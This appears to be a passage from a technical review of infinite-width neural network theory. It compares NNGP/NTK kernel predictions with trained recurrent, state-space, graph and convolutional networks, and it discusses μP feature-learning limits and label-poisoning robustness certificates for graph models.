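At width 10,000 and 300 steps, $c=3$ and $c^2/2=4.5$. Since $\sinh 4.5\approx45.0$, the energy is about 10 times the predicted value. The table shows how quickly the prediction fails at this width.

| Steps | $c$ | Energy, approximate formula | Energy, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.81 | 1.82 |
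| 300 | 3 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 400 | 4 | 186 | 177 |
| 500 | 5 | 10,700 | 9,400 |

The infinite-width value is therefore accurate as long as $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Quadrupling the width only doubles the number of steps for which it stays accurate.

This happens because every step uses the same matrix. Multiplying out $\|W^kx\|^2$ gives products of $k$ entries of $W$ and $k$ complex conjugates, and the Gaussian average of each product is a sum over the $k!$ ways of pairing the entries with the conjugates. If each step had its own matrix, only the pairing that matches every entry with the conjugate from the same step would contribute, and it would contribute exactly 1. A shared matrix allows all the other pairings. Each contributes at most $1/n^2$, but about $k^4/24$ of them contribute that much, so together they matter once $k^4$ is comparable to $n^2$. With 300 steps and 10,000 units,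 there are about 340 million such pairings, and they add 3.4 to the energy. Pairings with smaller contributions supply the rest.

*Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (Bar, Seleznova and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same scale from the eigenvalues of $W$. As the width grows, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 1, but the largest one usually lies outside it by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. After about $\sqrt n$ multiplications by $W$, this excess compounds into a factor that no longer shrinks with width. The argument gave only a lower bound on the growth, and the exact formula replaces that bound.

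Each layer of a feedforward network has its own matrix, so no direction is amplified repeatedly. In a linear feedforward network, the average energy stays at 1 at any depth, and the fluctuations become large only when the depth is comparable to the width. For 300 layers of 10,000 units, Aitchison's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.25 around the correct mean, while the recurrent network's mean is off by a factor of 10.

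The error is smaller when a new input arrives at every step, because the network has had little time to amplify recent inputs. With uncorrelated inputs of unit energy, the infinite-width prediction after 300 steps is 301. Seleznova's formula gives about 664 at a width of 10,000, or 2.2 times as much.

Lowering the recurrent variance also helps, because it reduces the influence of distant inputs. But a small reduction may not be enough. With $w=0.99$, the predicted energy of an input after 300 steps is 0.05, but the actual energy is 0.49. After 500 steps, the predicted energy is 0.007 and the actual energy is 62.

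### Does this affect real networks?

The kernel analysis makes $w=1$ look like a natural choice for a linear network, because it gives every step equal weight. Bar and colleagues tried the equivalent standard initialisation on three tasks with long sequences: CIFAR-10 images read one value at a time (about 3,000 steps), film reviews (up to 8,000) and nested arithmetic expressions (up to 2,000). The linear recurrent networks failed to train on all three because their states exploded. Bar and colleagues then reduced the initialisation variance by a factor that depends on the width, so that all the eigenvalues lie inside the unit disc with a probability of about 86%. The networks then reached accuracies of 81.5%, 87.6% and 47.5% on the three tasks. The exact size of the reduction mattered less than making one, since halving the variance gave 76.4%, 88.7% and 46.2%.

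Seleznova's simulations suggest that ReLU networks have the same problem. The simulations used recurrences with linear, ReLU and leaky ReLU activations (the last multiplies negative values by 0.5 instead of setting them to zero), with the variance chosen in each case to keep the infinite-width energy constant. The energy grew even faster with the two nonlinear activations than with the linear one. In feedforward networks with the same activations but a new matrix at every step, it stayed close to the predicted value. This fits Segadlo and colleagues' earlier finding that recurrent ReLU networks depart from the Gaussian limit sooner than deep networks of the same width.

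The length limit may also explain part of the benchmark results. The Gaussian-start network in those benchmarks used $w=2$, the boundary value for ReLU, and had at most 500 units, so $\sqrt n$ was at most about 22. Many of the sequences had hundreds of steps. For a linear network at its own boundary, with 500 units and 100 steps, the exact formula gives an energy about 770 times the infinite-width value. Exploding states could be one reason the Gaussian-start network did worst, although Alemohammad and colleagues did not report the size of the states.

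There is no proof yet for nonlinear recurrences. For real weights, Seleznova proves that the energy is at least as large as for complex weights, but gives no exact formula. The simulations also cover only unbounded activations. A network with $\tanh$ units cannot explode in this way because its units' outputs stay between -1 and 1, but its covariances could still drift from their predicted values.

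The theorem does not cover training either. The same formula gives the size of gradients passed back through a linear recurrence, which suggests that the tangent kernel at initialisation fails at a similar sequence length. But nobody has worked out how this affects training, or how long a sequence can be before a wide recurrent network leaves the kernel regime.

### What training does to the time steps

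In the infinite-width limit, a recurrent network and a deep network with separate weights at each step often have the same kernel. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, asked whether this still holds when the networks learn features. They scaled the readout weights down with width, so hidden representations change during training even in infinitely wide networks. They trained the networks by gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise, which, if run for long enough, samples weights from a Bayesian posterior. The theory can therefore describe the trained network without tracking its training.

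The theory predicts a kernel for the hidden states, which is the average over units of $\sigma(z_t)\sigma(z_{t'})$ for every pair of steps and inputs. Unlike the NNGP kernel, it depends on the training targets. The equations for the recurrent and deep networks differ only in the prior, which uses the covariances between all pairs of steps for the recurrent network but only those within a single step for the deep network.

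Consider a task with one input at the first step and one target at the last. For linear networks, the outcome depends on the strength of the learning signal relative to the initial weights,

$$\lambda=\frac{y^2}{v\,w^{T-2}\,u},$$

where $y$ is the size of the target, $T$ is the number of steps, and $u$, $w$ and $v$ set the variances of the input, recurrent and readout weights. Smaller initial weights make the signal relatively stronger. With eight steps, halving $w$ multiplies $\lambda$ by 64.

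Below a critical value of $\lambda$, the trained recurrent and deep networks have identical kernels and make the same predictions. Weight sharing makes no difference to either, as at initialisation, although both kernels already differ from the NNGP kernel. Above the critical value, the recurrent network's states at different steps become correlated, while the deep network's stay uncorrelated. This correlation grows from zero as the square root of the distance above the critical value. One eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix also separates from the rest at this point.

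The transition comes from a trade-off between fitting the target and staying close to what random weights would produce. A strong target requires a large state at the last step, which is unlikely under the prior. The recurrent network can make such a state more likely by aligning its states over time, because its prior depends on the correlations between them. But correlated states are also improbable, so alignment is favored only when the target is strong enough. In the deep network it is never favored, because the prior at each step does not depend on correlations between earlier steps.

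This changes the internal representations more than the predictions. Bauer and colleagues trained linear networks of width 2,048 on four inputs in two classes. Even above the threshold, both types of network grouped the inputs by class in the last step, and the similarities differed mainly in scale.

Predictions differ much more when the target is a sequence. In another experiment, the target was a sine wave that starts from a single input, and the networks were trained on its values at only some of the steps. The recurrent network filled in the missing steps, and when it was trained on more steps, its recurrent matrix acquired the pair of eigenvalues that generates the wave. The deep network could represent every function that the recurrent network could, but its weights were not tied across steps, and it output roughly zero wherever it had no target.

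A fixed recurrent kernel would also fail at this task. In a linear network whose only input comes at the first step, both the NNGP kernel and the NTK are zero between different steps, so regression with either kernel predicts zero at every step without a target. The recurrent network succeeds because training creates correlations between steps that the initial kernels lack. This failure is stronger evidence against the fixed kernels than a difference in average accuracy, because it identifies what they leave out.

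Bauer and colleagues checked their theory against the hidden states of trained finite networks. For a network with a sigmoid-shaped activation, trained to produce a ten-step cosine wave, they computed the cosine similarity between the measured and predicted kernel matrices after subtracting the mean of each. The agreement improved with width and was good at large but finite widths. The measured correlations between time steps also approached the predicted curve. In linear networks with four steps and 2,048 units, the correlation rose with $\lambda$, as predicted.

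These tests match representations after training, which the benchmarks do not examine. But the tasks are tiny, with one to four inputs and at most about ten steps, and the training noise only approximates that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The theory also keeps the number of steps fixed as the width grows, so it does not cover the long sequences where Seleznova's corrections matter.

### State-space and gated networks

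State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, are recurrent networks built around a linear recurrence, and engineers use them as an alternative to transformers for long sequences. Their recurrent matrix is usually diagonal, with entries chosen, rather than drawn at random, so that different units of the state forget at different rates. Mamba also lets the current input control how much the state takes in and passes on.

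Vankadara, Xu and colleagues proved in *On Feature Learning in Structured State Space Models* (2024) that these models are not, in general, tensor programs. The master theorem relies on all units of a layer having the same distribution in the limit, so that averages over units converge, but the units of a state-space model differ by design. With one standard way of converting the continuous equations into discrete steps, the $j$-th unit's contribution to the squared size of the state eventually falls as $1/j^2$, so the sum converges to a constant instead of growing in proportion to the number of units. An infinite-width limit may still exist, but neither the usual proof nor the usual rules for computing a kernel can establish it.

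This failure has practical effects, which Vankadara and colleagues measured by training Mamba models with three recurrent blocks on Wikipedia text and tracking how the sizes of the states, the outputs and their updates changed with width. Under the standard parameterisation, states and outputs exploded. Under the scaling that normally produces feature learning in wide networks, either the states vanished or the outputs exploded, depending on how the equations were converted into discrete steps. They derived a corrected scaling by following the signals through the recurrence directly, and it made all the measured sizes stable.

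With the corrected scaling, test loss improved steadily with width, whereas under the standard parameterisation it got worse beyond a certain width. The correction had a smaller advantage over the usual feature-learning scaling, mainly greater stability at high learning rates. The derivation takes the number of channels and the number of state units per channel to infinity one after the other, although practical models increase both together.

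None of these experiments compares a trained state-space model with a kernel predictor. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) does not either. It studies how a simplified Mamba block learns to let through class-relevant features. This is feature learning, which lies outside the kernel regime.

The evidence for gated networks covers only initialisation, where Yang's simulations confirmed the GRU's NNGP kernel. The benchmark on 56 datasets included trained GRUs, which reached 69.5% accuracy, but no GRU kernel, so it did not test whether such a kernel predicts the trained networks.

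## Do graph kernels predict what graph neural networks do?

Graph kernels often match the test accuracy of graph neural networks and reproduce several of their trends, but on some datasets the kernels do much worse. Most of the evidence comes from comparing the accuracy of kernels and networks without matching how they were trained. The networks typically train with dropout (which randomly switches off units), weight decay and an adaptive optimiser, none of which has a counterpart in the kernels.

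### Classifying whole graphs

In 2019 Du and colleagues tested the graph NTK on seven datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. Its closest neural-network counterpart is the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the features of neighbours and then applies several fully connected layers. The Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel is an older, non-neural method that compares tree-shaped patterns in the graphs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

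| Dataset | Graph NTK | GIN | GCN | Weisfeiler–Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 83.6 | 80.2 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 76.9 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 52.8 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| PTC | 67.9 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 59.9 |
| NCI1 | 84.2 | 82.7 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| MUTAG | 90.0 | 89.4 | 85.6 | 90.4 |
| PROTEINS | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 75.0 |

The kernel beat GIN on six of the seven datasets, but most of its leads were small compared with the variation between the ten validation folds. On PTC, for example, the standard deviation was about 7 points for both methods. The lead on COLLAB was clearer.

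Du and colleagues copied the graph neural networks' results from earlier papers. For the kernel, they searched 84 architectures and 120 regularisation strengths and reported accuracy on the validation folds, which may favour the kernel slightly. The choice of architecture mattered little, however. Using one fixed architecture for the social networks and another for the molecules and proteins lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on the six datasets for which they give figures.

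### Predicting labels within one graph

On citation networks, the kernels are about as accurate as the graph neural networks. Anson, Milsom and Aitchison (2024), in *Flexible infinite-width graph convolutional networks and the importance of representation learning*, compare the NNGP results of Niu and colleagues with those of the original GCN. The kernel was more accurate by 1.3 percentage points on Cora and by 0.6 on both Citeseer and PubMed.

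Cobanoglu compared more datasets and included models that ignore the graph and use only each node's own features. The first four rows of the table give the fraction of nodes classified correctly. The last three give $R^2$ for predicting the daily traffic of Wikipedia pages, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean.

| Dataset | Network, no graph | Graph network | NTK, no graph | Graph NTK |
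|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Citeseer | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| PubMed | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Wiki | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Chameleon | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Squirrel | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Crocodile | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

On the three citation networks, the graph improves the kernel and the network by similar amounts. On the other four datasets, the graph kernel does much better than the network, but so does the kernel without the graph, and by about as much, so message passing explains little of the lead. The kernels also fail to predict that using the graph makes the networks worse on all three Wikipedia datasets.

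The citation networks have few labels, about 140 for Cora and 60 for PubMed, and kernels also did best on small training sets for images. Tuning may also have helped the kernels. Cobanoglu chose their noise term on validation data but took the graph networks' settings from earlier papers and trained them without early stopping. Both kinds of model depended heavily on bias terms in the regression tasks. On Chameleon, removing the bias terms lowered $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.18 for the graph NNGP kernel and from 0.48 to −0.13 for the graph network.

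Cobanoglu also trained GCNs by plain gradient descent, which is closer to the theory. At width 512, the network classified only 10% of the nodes correctly on Cora. It had probably learned almost nothing, since its training loss was 0.16. If this is a mean squared error, a network that outputs zero for all seven classes would have a loss of $1/7\approx0.14$. Cobanoglu attributes the low accuracy to overfitting, but the high training loss suggests that the network did not fit even the training data. The result is therefore not evidence against the kernel.

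A more direct test used a social network of 34 people. With GCN aggregation, wider networks fitted the training labels better, and their weights and empirical NTK moved less, as the theory predicts. With a plain sum over neighbours, the weights and empirical NTK did not move less in wider networks. Cobanoglu suggests that the negative eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix are responsible. But $AKA^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues whatever $A$ is, so the scale of the sum is a more likely cause. Summing increases the kernel's largest eigenvalue, which lowers the critical learning rate, but both experiments used the same learning rate.

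### Aggregation rules, depth and skip connections

Sabanayagam and colleagues used the NTK to rank aggregation rules. In their model graph, node $i$ has a popularity $\pi_i$, and the weight of an edge is $p\,\pi_i\pi_j$ within a class and $q\,\pi_i\pi_j$ between two classes. Let $r=(p-q)/(p+q)$. For a linear network with $L$ aggregations and uncorrelated features of equal size, the NTK between two nodes is proportional to

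$$\big(1\pm r^{2L}\big)\,g_{ij},$$

with a plus sign for nodes of the same class and a minus sign otherwise. The factor $g_{ij}$ is 1 for row-averaging and $\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$ for the GCN rule. It is $\pi_i\pi_j$ for column normalisation, which divides each neighbour's features by that neighbour's degree. Row-averaging thus gives a kernel that depends only on class, while the other rules mix in popularity. The theory ranks row-averaging first, followed by the GCN rule, column normalisation and the plain sum.

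In GCNs trained on Cora, row-averaging generally beat the GCN rule across depths, which matches the first part of this ranking. The kernel also predicts that linear networks separate the classes as well as ReLU networks, and trained networks of both kinds performed about equally at depths 2, 4 and 8.

The best aggregation rule depends on whether popularity is informative for the task. If $p=q$ and nodes differ only in popularity, row-averaging makes the kernel constant, but the GCN rule keeps the differences. On IMDB-BINARY, where a node's only feature is its degree, Du and colleagues found that summing beat averaging for the kernel, as it does for networks.

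The term $r^{2L}$ also predicts oversmoothing. If links within a class are three times as common as links between classes, $r=1/2$, and the correlation between nodes of different classes rises from 0.88 after two aggregations to 0.99997 after eight. Trained GCNs without skip connections also lost accuracy on Cora as depth increased.

Regression without noise can separate two classes however small the gap between them. A small gap can still lower accuracy when random variation in the graph is larger than the gap, or when gradient descent stops before fitting it. Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of separation misses some trends in accuracy. Depth can even help in graph classification, as on NCI1, where the kernels that Du and colleagues tested improved as the number of blocks rose from 8 to 16. Nodes within one molecule may become alike while the sums over the nodes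 of two different molecules remain distinct.

With skip connections back to the input, the kernel keeps a gap between classes even at infinite depth, which is consistent with the success of such connections in trained GCNs. Among other designs, jumping knowledge improved the kernel on both datasets Du and colleagues examined, but Cobanoglu's skip connections, which pass on each layer's values from before and after the activation function, lowered $R^2$ for both the kernel and the network on all three Wikipedia datasets.

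### Can large initial weights prevent oversmoothing?

Epping, René and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth*, used the NNGP kernel to predict that GCNs stop oversmoothing if their initial weights have a large enough variance. They confirmed the prediction in finite networks by training a linear classifier on the outputs of random GCNs.

The three-node path from the kernel's derivation shows how this can happen. Row-averaging halves the difference between the two ends, so it divides their mean squared difference by 4. If the weights have variance $w/n$, the weights and the activation function together multiply a small mean squared difference by $\chi=w\,\mathbb E[\sigma'(z)^2]$. The ends therefore stay distinct if $\chi>4$.

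For ReLU, raising $w$ scales the nodes' shared part and their differences by the same factor, so the correlation between nodes still tends to 1, in agreement with the theorem of Niu and colleagues. A bounded activation limits the shared part, so the differences can remain comparable to it. With the error function, the threshold on this path is $w\approx35$, compared with 0.79 for a network without aggregation. The threshold depends on the graph and on how much each node's own value counts in the aggregation, but this example suggests that it can be far above the values of $w$ used in ordinary initialisations.

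### Graph attention

In a graph attention network (GAT), each attention head gives every edge a score, and a softmax turns the scores of a node's edges into aggregation weights that sum to 1. As with other attention networks, large width alone does not make the outputs Gaussian. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, show this for a one-layer GAT on random graphs of 100 nodes. With width 1,000, the outputs were clearly not Gaussian, but they were close to Gaussian when the network also had 100 heads. A deep network needs wide layers as well as many heads, because with narrow layers the features from the layer below would still have a random covariance.

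*Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* derives the kernel when both numbers grow. Let $E_{ai}$ be the score that node $a$ gives its neighbour $i$, and $S_{ai}$ the resulting weight. Up to constants, one layer computes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(E_{ai},E_{bj})=K_{ab}+K_{ij},\qquad \Sigma_{ab}=\sum_{i\in N_a}\sum_{j\in N_b}\mathbb E\big[S_{ai}S_{bj}\big]\,K_{ij},$$

where $N_a$ is the set of neighbours of $a$ and $K$ is the covariance of the features from the layer below. In a GCN, the expectation is replaced by the fixed product $A_{ai}A_{bj}$. The softmax has no closed form here, so the paper also studies linear attention, where the weights equal the scores. Without a further activation function, the recursion becomes

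$$K\;\leftarrow\;K\odot\big(AKA^\top\big)+A\,(K\odot K)\,A^\top .$$

The first term is the GCN kernel multiplied by the current similarity of the two nodes, so nodes that are already distinct mix less. On the three-node path, using the averaging weights for $A$, the correlation between the two end nodes is 0.25, 0.28 and 0.33 after one, two and three layers, compared with 0.96 after three GCN layers.

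The paper then asks when communities survive depth. Suppose a graph has two equal communities, with link probability $p$ inside each and $q$ between them. Let the kernel have the value $x$ within communities and $y$ between them, and measure the separation by $\rho=(x-y)/(x+y)$. A linear GCN layer multiplies $\rho$ by $r^2$, so the separation always vanishes. From the linear attention recursion we get

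$$\rho\;\leftarrow\;\frac{F\rho}{1+\tfrac12(1+r^2)\rho^2},\qquad F=\frac{2(p^2-pq+q^2)}{(p+q)^2}.$$

The separation stays above zero if $F>1$, which requires one kind of link to be more than $2+\sqrt3\approx3.7$ times as likely as the other. The paper's closed form omits the $\rho^2$ term, which changes the limit but not the threshold. With $p=9q$, the separation converges to 0.75 with attention, while ten GCN layers reduce an initial separation of 1 to about 0.01. With $p=3q$, it goes to zero with both, though much more slowly with attention.

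Graph transformers let nodes that are not neighbours influence each other. Graphormer adds positional encodings, which describe each node's place in the graph, at every layer. In the analysis, its kernel tends to the similarity of these encodings, so it still distinguishes communities if the encodings do. The worked example assumes encodings that match the expected adjacency matrix, which gives the kernel the community structure directly. Specformer instead filters the graph's spectrum. It keeps communities distinct if the filter amplifies the direction that separates them at least as much as the uniform direction. Training might find such a filter, but the NNGP kernel cannot show this because it averages over random filters.

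In experiments on PubMed and Chameleon, the GCN kernel lost accuracy with depth, while the GAT kernel stayed stable. Results for the two transformer kernels varied by dataset. Adding eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a common positional encoding, reduced the decline for all the architectures. With suitable encodings, the Graphormer kernel improved with depth on Chameleon and on artificial graphs with communities. These experiments test kernels, so they do not establish that trained transformers avoid oversmoothing for the same reason.

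Cobanoglu's comparison with trained GATs is less encouraging. On Cora, the attention kernels scored 0.79 and the GAT 0.82, but on Chameleon the attention NTK had an $R^2$ of −8.75, compared with 0.43 for the GAT. The kernels' linear attention probably contributes to this failure. Unlike softmax weights, linear attention scores don't sum to 1, so nodes with many links can have very large kernel values.

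### When do representations need to change?

Anson and colleagues tested this with a graph convolutional deep kernel machine, a kernel model whose hidden layers can adapt to the labels. It treats the kernel matrix $G^\ell$ of every layer as adjustable and maximises

$$\log P(Y\mid G^L)-\nu\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}D_{\rm KL}\Big(\mathcal N(0,G^\ell)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal N\big(0,A\,K(G^{\ell-1})A^\top\big)\Big),$$

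where $K(\cdot)$ is the kernel's activation step. The first term rewards kernels that make the labels $Y$ likely. The second penalises the distance between each layer's kernel and the one that random weights would give. A small $\nu$ lets the kernels move far, and as $\nu$ goes to infinity the model becomes the fixed NNGP kernel.

The table orders nine datasets by homophily, the fraction of edges that join nodes with the same label. The other columns give test accuracy in percent.

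| Dataset | Homophily | Fixed kernel | Flexible kernel | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | 0.05 | 67.1 | 75.6 | 83.4 |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 27.0 | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| Chameleon | 0.24 | 39.1 | 70.8 | 67.8 |
| Amazon Ratings | 0.38 | 41.6 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Tolokers | 0.60 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Minesweeper | 0.68 | 80.1 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| PubMed | 0.80 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.0 |
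| Cora | 0.81 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.5 |

The fixed kernel does as well as the others on the three citation networks but much worse on most of the less homophilous graphs. The flexible kernel closes most of the gap except on Roman Empire, where dropout helped the GCN. The relation between homophily and the gain from flexibility is statistically significant ($p=0.04$), though it is based on nine datasets.

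These results show that flexibility helps this kernel, but low homophily may not be the reason. In the two-community models, the GCN kernel depends on $r^2$, so it separates the communities equally well whether most links join nodes in the same community or in different ones. The citation networks also have far fewer labels than the other graphs, which favours a fixed kernel.

The fixed kernel may also have been a poor one. It scored about 80% on Minesweeper, the same as always answering "no mine" would, since a fifth of the cells are mines. Anson and colleagues used no bias term, and Cobanoglu found that removing the bias term ruined the kernels' traffic predictions on Chameleon and Squirrel. With a bias term, Cobanoglu's fixed kernels predicted traffic on both graphs better than the trained networks did.

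Anson and colleagues also concluded that graph classification needs representation learning, but this is too general. Their fixed kernel scored 66.2% on MUTAG, 58.5% on NCI1 and 67.0% on PROTEINS, while their flexible one scored 87.3%, 71.0% and 71.4%. However, the fixed NTK of Du and colleagues had already reached 90.0%, 84.2% and 75.6%. The two studies differ in kernel, architecture and evaluation, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show that a fixed kernel can do well on these datasets.

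### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate proves that a prediction will not change if an attacker alters the data within some limit. Ayday and colleagues describe attacks on the training data as the hardest case for graph networks, and cite certificates against such attacks as a practical use of the graph NTK. Checking a network directly would mean retraining it for every possible attack, whereas a kernel predictor can be analyzed through its formula.

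The idea is easiest to see for kernel regression with labels $\pm1$. The prediction at a node is a sum of contributions $c_iy_i$, where the coefficients $c_i$ depend on the graph and the features but not on the labels. Flipping label $i$ changes the prediction by $-2c_iy_i$, so the worst attack on a positive prediction flips the labels with the largest positive contributions. If the contributions are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the prediction is 0.9. One flip can lower it only to 0.1, but two can lower it to −0.5, so the predicted class is certified against one flip but not two.

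*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) uses support vector machines instead. A support vector machine's coefficients change with the labels, so finding the worst attack requires solving a mixed-integer linear program.

Such a certificate is exact for the kernel predictor. It holds for a finite network only if, for every set of labels the attacker could produce, the network's output differs from the kernel's by less than the remaining margin, which is 0.1 after one flip in the example. The limit theorems make this likely for a sufficiently wide network trained as the theory assumes. But Anson and colleagues tried only 16 to 128 units per layer in their standard GCNs, and also considered dropout. For networks like these, the certificate is only an estimate of robustness.

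## Which wide-network theories predict trained networks better?

For convolutional networks on simple image tasks, an infinite-width limit in which the hidden layers keep learning best matches ordinary training. This limit is very hard to compute, and the evidence for it comes from comparing networks of different widths, not from solving its equations for real images. A theory of Bayesian networks whose width is comparable to the number of training examples gives predictions that take less compute. These agree with much of what finite networks do on individual images, but this has been shown only in small experiments. Deep kernel machines come closest to the accuracy of trained networks, but they are a new learning method and do not describe an existing one.

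### Scaling the network so that features move

In the NTK parameterisation, training changes each hidden unit's activity by about $1/\sqrt n$, which vanishes at infinite width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a family of scalings in which the weights of layer $l$ are $n^{-a_l}$ times trainable numbers with initial variance $n^{-2b_l}$, and the learning rate is proportional to $n^{-c}$. The activations or outputs diverge as the network widens if the learning rate is too large, and the output never changes if it is too small. Yang and Hu proved that every choice between these extremes has an infinite-width limit, in which either the last hidden layer's features change or training follows a fixed kernel, but never both.

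The maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging as width grows. It sets $a_1=-\tfrac12$ for the input layer, $a_{L+1}=\tfrac12$ for the readout and $a_l=0$ in between, with $b_l=\tfrac12$ everywhere and $c=0$. Absorbing the multipliers into the weights makes μP easier to compare with the NTK parameterisation. The table shows how the initial variance and learning rate then scale with width.

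| Layer | NTK: variance | NTK: learning rate | μP: variance | μP: learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | $n$ |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | 1 |
| Readout | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |

The same scaling applies to convolutional networks, with $n$ the number of channels.

Features now move because a gradient step changes the hidden pre-activations by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. One step on a hidden matrix $W$ adds a multiple of $\eta\,\delta s^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ is the gradient at the layer above and $s$ is the activity of the layer below. For another input with activity $s'$, the pre-activations change in proportion to $\eta\,\delta\,(s\cdot s')$, and the inner product is of order $n$. In μP the readout weights are of size $1/n$, so $\delta$ is too, and with $\eta$ of order 1 each pre-activation changes by order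 1. In the NTK parameterisation, $\delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ but $\eta$ is of order $1/n$, so the change is only of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Shrinking both the hidden weights and the readout works less well than shrinking the readout alone. *Integrable* parameterisation shrinks both and also allows feature learning, but in the experiments in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025), the features of three-layer networks became less diverse as width grew. Under the standard parameterisation, the features stayed close to their initial values. Only μP produced features that both changed and stayed diverse.

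Yang and Hu computed the μP limit of fully connected networks exactly for two tasks, learning word vectors and recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. The infinite network outperformed the two fixed kernels and the finite networks, whose performance approached that of the infinite network as they widened. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the limit to other architectures and to adaptive optimisers.

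### Kernels that depend on the training run

In the μP limit, the similarity of two inputs in a hidden layer is still non-random, but it changes during training and depends on the labels. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derives equations for these changing kernels using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered systems. The units of a very wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, so following a typical unit is enough.

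Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, give the equations for one hidden layer. Let $z(x)$ be the unit's pre-activation, $a$ its readout weight and $\Delta_j=y_j-f(x_j)$ the error on example $j$. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, and with $x_j\cdot x$ suitably normalised,

$$\frac{dz(x)}{dt}=\gamma\sum_j\Delta_j\,a\,\sigma'\big(z(x_j)\big)\,x_j\cdot x,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\gamma\sum_j\Delta_j\,\sigma\big(z(x_j)\big),\qquad f(x)=\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[a\,\sigma(z(x))\big].$$

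At initialization, $a$ is a standard Gaussian and $z$ is a Gaussian process with covariance $x\cdot x'$. The expectation is over units. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the features change, and as it goes to zero the network approaches the kernel regime.

An infinitely wide linear network with a single training example, input 1 and target 1, can be solved by hand. The equations become $\dot z=\gamma\Delta a$ and $\dot a=\gamma\Delta z$, so $a+z$ grows while $a-z$ shrinks by the same factor. Training stops when $\mathbb E[az]=\gamma$. By then the hidden-layer kernel $\mathbb E[z^2]$ has grown from 1 to $\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$, which is 1.005 for $\gamma=0.1$, 1.41 for $\gamma=1$ and 10.05 for $\gamma=10$.

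Deeper networks need a memory of the whole training run. Suppose that step $s$ adds $g(s)\phi(s)^\top/n$ to a hidden matrix, where $\phi(s)$ is the activity of the layer below and $g(s)$ combines the error, the learning rate and the scaled gradient. A unit in the layer above then has the pre-activation

$$z(t)=u(t)+\sum_{s<t}\big[C(t,s)+R(t,s)\big]\,g(s).$$

Here $C(t,s)$ is the average of $\phi(t)\phi(s)$ over units, and $u$ is Gaussian with covariance $C$. The $C$ term in the sum comes from the updates to the matrix. The $R$ term arises because backpropagation uses the transpose of the same matrix, which creates the correlation that tensor programs have to track. $R$ measures how strongly the activity at step $t$ responds to gradients sent back at step $s$. The equations are self-consistent, meaning that $C$ and $R$ determine how the units behave and must match the averages over those units.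 Solving them usually means simulating a large sample of units.

This takes far more computation than a fixed kernel, because $C$ has an entry for every pair of inputs and every pair of training steps. For a convolutional network, the entries also cover every pair of pixels. For 100 CIFAR-10 images and 100 steps, one full-resolution layer would have about $10^{14}$ entries.

### Agreement across widths

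Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, avoided these equations by testing whether μP networks stop changing as they widen. They trained networks of several widths, mostly on data that did not repeat, and used the widest as a stand-in for the infinite one. On CIFAR-5m, residual networks with 128 channels had nearly the same loss as wider ones throughout one pass over the five million images. Similar agreement took about 512 channels for four passes through ImageNet, and a transformer width of about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text.

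Networks of different widths also agreed on individual test inputs throughout training on CIFAR-5m, and on their hidden-layer similarities. After training, the pre-activations in a residual network's final block were clearly not Gaussian, yet their distribution was almost the same at every large width. Fixed kernels cannot reproduce this change in the hidden layers. Networks with the NTK parameterisation did not have the same agreement across widths.

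On harder tasks, narrow networks fell behind wider ones as training went on, and the width needed to match the widest network grew. Part of the gap came from random variation between initialisations, which averaging several networks removes. But Vyas and colleagues found that a single wide network still beat an ensemble of narrow ones, so most of the gap was a systematic effect of width. When they trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, the test error converged, but the training error still depended on width even in the widest networks they tried.

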